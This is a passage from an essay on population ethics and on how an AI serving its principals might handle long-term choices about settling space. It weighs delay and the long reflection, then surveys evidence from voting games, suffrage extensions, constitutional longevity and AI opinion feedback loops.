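Waiting is itself a population choice, so it isn't a neutral way to leave that choice for later. Bostrom (2003) points out in *Astronomical Waste* that any action with a significant effect on the future will probably lead to a separate set of people. Suppose a stable population of ten billion, each living for eighty years, spends 10,000 years reflecting. About 1.25 trillion people will live and die in that time, more than would ever live under Estates. Nearly all of them will owe their existence to the decision to wait, and if their lives are good they will accept that decision, just as the people of Estates or Settlement would accept the one that led to their existence.

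Waiting unavoidably determines who will exist, but it leaves open how many people will live afterwards and how well. On an impersonal view, that is nearly everything that makes the choice between Estates and Settlement important. If the reflection ended in favour of Settlement, most of its thousand trillion places would still be available.

Delay could badly harm people alive today. Bostrom notes that they may die of old age before they can benefit from new technology, and in his 2026 model the best delay is often short. An AI serving people who mainly wanted to live longer would not wait 10,000 years to give them better medicine.

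In MacAskill's version of the long reflection, people have far more advanced technology than we do now and mostly put off settling space. They could cure ageing on Earth in the meantime. Keeping choices open might then require much less sacrifice from people alive today, though longer lives would also slow the arrival of new principals.

For people who count possible lives, the losses from delay look immense. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, our local group of galaxy clusters, has 10^13 stars, each able to support 10^10 biological people, for a total of 10^23 people at a time. Each century of delay therefore loses about that many lives, or more than ten trillion a second. If people ran as computer programs instead, the loss would be around 10^29 lives a second.

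Yet Bostrom concludes that people who want to maximise total well-being should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay uses only a small part of the time available. He estimates that lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, 10,000 years of reflection would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of a good outcome by a thousandth of a percentage point.

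A much stronger objection is that the waiting might never end. Hanson argues that small, ordinary choices add up within a few decades to changes that are too hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would require much closer control than preventing a nuclear war, and he thinks such control would amount to a world government. (Ord, by contrast, hopes that a bare minimum of binding international rules could provide existential security.) People would also get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going for ever.

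Some temporary moratoriums have become permanent, while others have ended. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government announced a three-month shutdown of the country's oldest nuclear reactors. Those reactors never restarted, and Germany closed its last ones in 2023. But biologists who paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 agreed on safety rules the following year and resumed their work.

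Even a small risk that a pause on settling space becomes permanent would matter over 10,000 years. If the risk were one in a thousand each century, the total would be about 9.5%. By Bostrom's exchange rate, that is as bad as delaying settlement by 95 million years, or 9,500 times the length of the pause. A permanent pause would also badly disappoint anyone who had agreed to it in the hope of Settlement, since the stars would stay as empty as under Estates.

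The pause could have an expiry date too. If it ends automatically unless people renew it, no small group can prolong it by blocking a vote. But if it ends before people have agreed on anything better, whoever sends out the first spacecraft may claim everything. Intelsat's interim agreements were more promising because they set a time for negotiating permanent ones. This approach would need good luck or good enforcement to work when one party could gain a galaxy by leaving the negotiations.

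### Later people who make poor use of their freedom

Keeping choices open answers the objection about final decisions more directly than prediction does, because newcomers can change a plan without anyone having to guess what they will want. It can't bring back people who die in the meantime, and it doesn't help those who will be born only if somebody acts soon. It also gives the people of Settlement no say while Estates is in force. But if the heirs to the estates decide that their ancestors chose wrongly, they can still change the plan.

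The case for keeping choices open assumes that later people will choose well. MichaelA quotes an objection by Lukas Gloor, who writes about reducing future suffering. Gloor accepts that careful, altruistic successors might use their options wisely, but points out that we have least reason to fear a future in their hands. Gloor argues that the worst futures are more likely to come about because things go wrong unexpectedly and compassionate people never gain control. A comment on Soares's essay similarly points out that leaving the future free also leaves people free to torture.

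Later principals may also favor themselves over the generations after them. Keeping choices open does not correct this, and it can remove the protection that a binding decision sometimes gives those generations. If the order to build the sea wall had to be renewed every twenty years, it would come up for a vote just when Generation 2 had to pay for the wall.

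## Evidence on whether newcomers change inherited decisions

Generation 2 will build the sea wall only if it cares enough about Generation 3 to pay for it. Nobody has tested how much real people care about their successors when an AI is in charge, or whether newcomers would then use a vote to change what they inherit. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory games, past extensions of the vote, surveys, and the histories of science and constitutions.

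### Sparing people who have no vote

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) uses a game in which a generation of five people shares a pool of 100 units. Each person may take up to 20. The pool refills for the next generation if they take 50 or fewer in total; otherwise, all later generations get nothing. Each generation has an 80% chance of being followed by another. Later players have no say in what earlier ones do and cannot reward or punish them, so purely selfish players would always take 20.

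When players decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10. But of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation, only four had refilled, and by the fourth generation none were left. A single greedy player can empty a pool, because if four people take 10 and one takes 20, the total is 60, which is 10 more than five fair shares.

Other groups voted. Each player proposed an amount, and everyone received the median of the five proposals. All 20 of these pools survived until their games ended.

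Voting helps so much partly because a group is far more likely to have a majority who hold back than to have every member hold back. Suppose 68% of people choose 10, the rest choose 20, and groups of five form at random. All five members will choose 10 only about 15% of the time, but at least three will do so 81% of the time. Voting also made the players more generous, perhaps because nobody had to fear being the only one to hold back. With a vote, 88% proposed 10 or less, and at that rate at least three out of five will do so nearly 99% of the time.

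The vote worked only if it bound everyone. In a partial-voting version, three players had to accept the median of their own proposals while the other two took whatever they liked. Hauser and colleagues simulated long games by drawing at random from the choices people had made. After fifteen generations, 84% of the pools survived under full voting and 1.5% under partial voting. This suggests another reason to keep an AI under common control, since people who each had their own AI would be like the players who decided individually.

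*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) repeated the game online with 415 people and a stricter limit of 40 units. Groups refilled the pool 17% of the time when their members chose individually and 88% when they voted. The rates were similar, at 23% and 85%, when players were told only that the limit was between 30 and 50.

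Balmford and colleagues also applied the median rule after the fact to choices that people had made without a vote. In simulations with a known limit, this raised the share of pools that refilled from 19% to 33%, whereas real votes raised it to 90%. Most of the improvement therefore came from people choosing differently when they knew that a vote would bind everyone. When players didn't know the limit, the median rule accounted for more of the improvement, raising the share from 8% to 56%, compared with 78% for real votes.

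Another 316 people signed up for this experiment but found that earlier players had already emptied their pool. They read the rules and answered the comprehension questions but earned no bonus. They could not correct the earlier players' decision because it was final before they joined.

Striking results from small experiments do not always replicate. The Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018) describes a project that repeated 21 prominent social science experiments. Eight failed to replicate, and the effects averaged about half their original size. Balmford and colleagues cite the same project as evidence that median voting is robust, and their own results also support this.

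A bigger problem is that players gave up little by being generous. The most anyone could earn in the later experiment, beyond a small fee, was a dollar. In the original game, a generation that spared the pool gave up only 50 units, while its successors could expect to gain 200 between them if they spared it too. Players would think this worthwhile if they cared about their successors more than a quarter as much as themselves. To build the sea wall, Generation 2 would have to care more than three-quarters as much. When Hauser and colleagues lowered the limit, so that sparing the pool meant giving up more for a smaller benefit, each cut of ten units made a voting group about 15 percentage points less likely to spare it.

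Balmford and colleagues note that progress on climate change has been poor even though democracy is fairly common. They also cite an experiment in which elected representatives cooperated less well. An AI might avoid the problem with representatives by consulting its principals directly.

People may also be kinder to the future when they expect to be in it. *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) gave players in a similar game a 50% chance of passing the resource on to themselves. This increased cooperation, except among players who were also listening to a recording of people chatting. Chang and colleagues suspect that the noise made the group feel larger and players' own chance of benefiting feel smaller. Someone who expected to live for 1,400 years would have a personal stake in many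 later decisions, though she would share it with billions of others. That stake is one advantage of long lives to weigh against the slower arrival of new voters.

### What new voters change

Some American states gave women the vote years before others did, so researchers can look at what changed when each state did so. Miller (2008), in *Women’s Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, found that legislators changed how they voted immediately after suffrage laws passed, and that local spending on public health rose suddenly. The money paid for large door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8–15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year across the country. The fall occurred only in infectious diseases that better hygiene could prevent, which makes it less likely that general prosperity was the cause. (Miller has since posted a corrected version of the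 mortality data, so the exact percentages deserve less confidence than the direction.)

This is close to what a defender of inclusion at birth would hope for. The new voters quickly changed a policy they had inherited, and the change mainly benefited children, who still had no vote. But women were about half of the adult population and got the vote all at once, whereas a new generation joins the electorate a few per cent at a time. The effect also may not be universal. Strøm reports in *The effects of voting franchise extension on education policy* that American studies consistently find that women's suffrage raised spending on education and health, but that the European evidence is more mixed.

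A lower voting age is a better model of newcomers like Ida. Norway let sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds vote in 20 municipalities in the 2011 local elections. *School Spending and Extension of the Youth Voting Franchise* (Nyhus and Strøm, 2019) found that spending on compulsory schools in those municipalities fell by about 2% relative to the rest of the country. The new voters had just left these schools and no longer had anything to gain from them, so Nyhus and Strøm consider the result consistent with selfish voting.

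If that explanation is right, the teenagers acted as a self-interested generation would after becoming principals, saving money at the expense of those next in line. But the effect seems too large for selfish votes alone to explain, because the teenagers added only 3.4% to the electorate. Nyhus and Strøm use the kind of model in which a council's spending is a weighted average of what different groups want. If each group's weight is its share of the voters, a 2% cut implies that the teenagers wanted to cut school spending by about 60%, which is unlikely.

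The 20 municipalities were also unusual. The ministry chose them from 143 applicants, looking for places already trying to involve young people in politics, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. The published version of the paper, *School spending and extension of the youth voting franchise*, is more cautious than the draft. It reports no support for the idea that the new voters preferred higher school spending, and estimates that "point toward negative impacts".

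In a separate paper on the same trial, Nyhus and Strøm found that the youth vote led to larger local deficits, mainly in councils with few parties and many socialist members. They note that young people tend to be less patient and more willing to take risks, but want further evidence before concluding that this explains the deficits. The result is worrying for inclusion at birth, because later taxpayers will have to cover the deficits.

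Young voters seem to get more of what they use. Bertocchi, Dimico and colleagues (2020), in *Youth Enfranchisement, Political Responsiveness, and Education Expenditure*, studied American laws that let people register before they are old enough to vote. These laws increased young people's participation and shifted state spending towards higher education, which young people most want funded. Nyhus and Strøm cite an earlier version of the study, which estimated that youth turnout rose by 8.2% and spending on higher education by 6%.

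Young politicians also have an effect. Baskaran, Hessami and Schirner (2022) studied Bavarian municipal elections from 1996 to 2014, using contests between candidates of the same party for its last seats. When these contests are close, whether the younger or the older candidate wins is largely luck. Municipalities with more young councillors spent more on child care and schools, but this depended on the age of local voters. The young councillors were apparently responding to the people who could re-elect them.

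Differences in life stage can explain the apparent conflict between the Bavarian and Norwegian results. A councillor in her thirties may well have a child at school, while a seventeen-year-old has just left school. Giving either of them power moves policy towards what people at that stage of life need. The results are good evidence that newcomers can correct the neglect of their own interests, but they give much less reason to expect newcomers to look after people who arrive later, unless those people are their children.

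### Whether people change their minds or new people replace them

Newcomers matter less if the people already in charge keep reconsidering. In a 2020 study, the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey examined how often adults reconsider, using a survey in which the same Americans answered the same questions three times over four years.

Kiley and Vaisey's method depends on what happens after an answer changes. Suppose a woman rates her agreement with a statement as 2 out of 5, then as 4 two years later. If she has really changed her mind, her third answer should be about 4. If she has a settled view and her answers vary around it, the third is more likely to be about 3. Across 183 attitudes and behaviours, they found that the settled-view pattern usually fitted better. Most changes were temporary or measurement errors. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people and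 on prominent public issues.

This strengthens the case for admitting newcomers, since a society whose adults seldom change their minds will depend on new people for much of its change. It also makes very long lives more troubling. Still, four years is a short time, and people who lived for a thousand years might change a great deal, though slowly. What to do with the stars would also presumably be a prominent public issue, and adults do sometimes change their minds permanently on such issues.

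The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) tested Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active and compared their fields with those of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a field's leader while that person was alive.

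Many of these outsiders were established scientists who had been working elsewhere, rather than the new generation Planck expected to bring new ideas. The change came after somebody left, whereas giving people a say from birth adds newcomers without removing anyone. If AI-developed medicine lets the original ten billion live for many centuries, newcomers with a vote may still hesitate to challenge people who have led every debate for 500 years.

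### How long founding rules last

Written constitutions are perhaps the most deliberate attempts to bind later generations, and most have not lasted long. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions since 1789 and estimated that half last no more than about nineteen years, which happens to be the term after which Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire.

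A constitution's short lifespan shows that its founders could not control the future, but it doesn't show that newcomers could. Many constitutions ended in coups or other upheavals rather than through calm review, and the people who replaced them were often soldiers or politicians who had been adults when the old ones began.

Some constitutions also last far longer than average. If all constitutions faced the same constant risk and half were gone after nineteen years, only about one in 5,700 would last 237 years, as the American one has. The world has never had nearly that many national constitutions, so some must be much harder to replace than others. These exceptions matter more than the average to anyone worried about lock-in, because a single lasting arrangement for the stars could be enough to cause it.

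Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton also found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are easier to amend and if more groups took part in making them. This suggests that people who can change part of an arrangement have less reason to overthrow all of it, which supports a middle position between Jefferson's and Madison's. It also means that a constitution can last a long time even if newcomers change parts of it. But all these constitutions relied on people to enforce them, so their history is a poor guide to what would happen if an AGI enforced one.

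### An AI that repeats people's opinions back to them

Many newcomers will form their views partly by talking to an AI. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a language model learns people's beliefs, repeats them to its users, and then learns from those users again. In the paper, "lock-in" means that a belief has become dominant and hard to dislodge, which is narrower than the sense used for decisions about the stars.

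Their mathematical model has one AI and several users, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each user repeatedly takes noisy measurements and tells the AI what they think. The AI combines these views and broadcasts the result. The users treat this broadcast as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions. They therefore count some evidence twice and report too much confidence, which the AI passes on to everyone else.

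Let λ₁ be how far the AI trusts each user, λ₂ how far each user trusts the AI, and N the number of users plus the AI. On both scales, 0 means ignoring the other's view and 1 means accepting its stated confidence in full. The group converges on the truth if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ < 1

and on a falsehood if the left-hand side is greater than 1. Suppose there are 100 users and both levels of trust are 0.1. Each user's view reaches the AI at a tenth of its strength, and a tenth of that comes back, so each user hears a hundredth of everyone's confidence. With 100 users, these hundredths add up to 1, and old opinions return at full strength. With any more trust than this, confidence in old opinions grows exponentially while new measurements accumulate only steadily, so the measurements eventually stop mattering.

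Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight when there are more opinions, so the condition may be harder to meet in a large population than it looks. Their analysis also leaves out some things that could break the loop, such as fact-checking and an AI's ability to discover things independently of people.

The model does not include births. If a newcomer joined late and trusted the AI as much as everyone else did, her few measurements would compete with the confidence her predecessors had accumulated. She could avoid their mistake only by trusting the AI much less. Having no history with the AI might protect her with the assistants that Tomašev and colleagues modelled, but it would not in this loop, because she would inherit other people's history.

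They also simulated the loop with 100 agents, each played by a small language model. The agents started with opinions from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model, which learned its views from them. One of the four topics was whether population decline is good for future young people. Some agents at first worried that a shrinking workforce would harm innovation, but came to think that a well-managed decline would benefit future generations. On all four topics, most of the variety of opinion disappeared and the group ended up near one extreme. The simulation shows that such a loop can make opinions more alike, but the agents were told how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence.

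Evidence from real conversations is less clear. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of chats by about 167,000 users of a site that gave access to OpenAI's models, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Variety declined over time among people using GPT-4 but increased among people using the older GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three model version changes that had enough data to check. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

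Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and are not certain what caused the drops. People may also ask an AI about a narrower range of things without holding a narrower range of beliefs. And a year of chats can't show whether children who grow up with such systems will differ less from their parents.

### What people want for those who may never exist

In all the studies of voting and turnover, the people concerned would have existed whatever was decided. The Norwegian teenagers were born long before their councils set the school budgets. In the laboratory games, the chance of another generation was fixed in advance and didn't depend on how much the players took. These studies therefore test the ordinary case, like Ida and the groundwater, and not population choices. They can't show that inclusion at birth would correct the choice of Estates over Settlement, because nobody has ever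 extended the vote to people whom an earlier decision kept from existing.

For population choices, the more useful evidence is what living people think about creating others. *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), by Lucius Caviola and colleagues, reports nine experiments with almost 5,800 participants. On average, participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones, so Narveson's neutrality about making happy people is not the usual intuition, at least when people are asked directly. Participants also gave suffering more weight than happiness, judging a population good overall only if happy people outnumbered unhappy ones.

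Participants also cared about both total and average welfare, which sometimes led them to strange conclusions. Imagine ten people with a welfare of −80, on a scale where anything below zero is worse than no life. Adding ten more people at −40 raises the average to −60 but lowers the total from −800 to −1,200. Participants tended to prefer such additions, even though they only add suffering. When Caviola and colleagues prompted them to reflect, they gave more weight to the total.

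If lives under Estates and Settlement were equally good, these intuitions would favour Settlement, so an AI's principals might choose it without anyone representing the people it would create. But choosing Settlement would require the ten billion to give up estates that they slightly prefer, while judging one population better than another requires no sacrifice. Because reflection affects these intuitions, an AI that asked the ten billion for a quick answer might also carry out a different plan than if it first gave them time to think.
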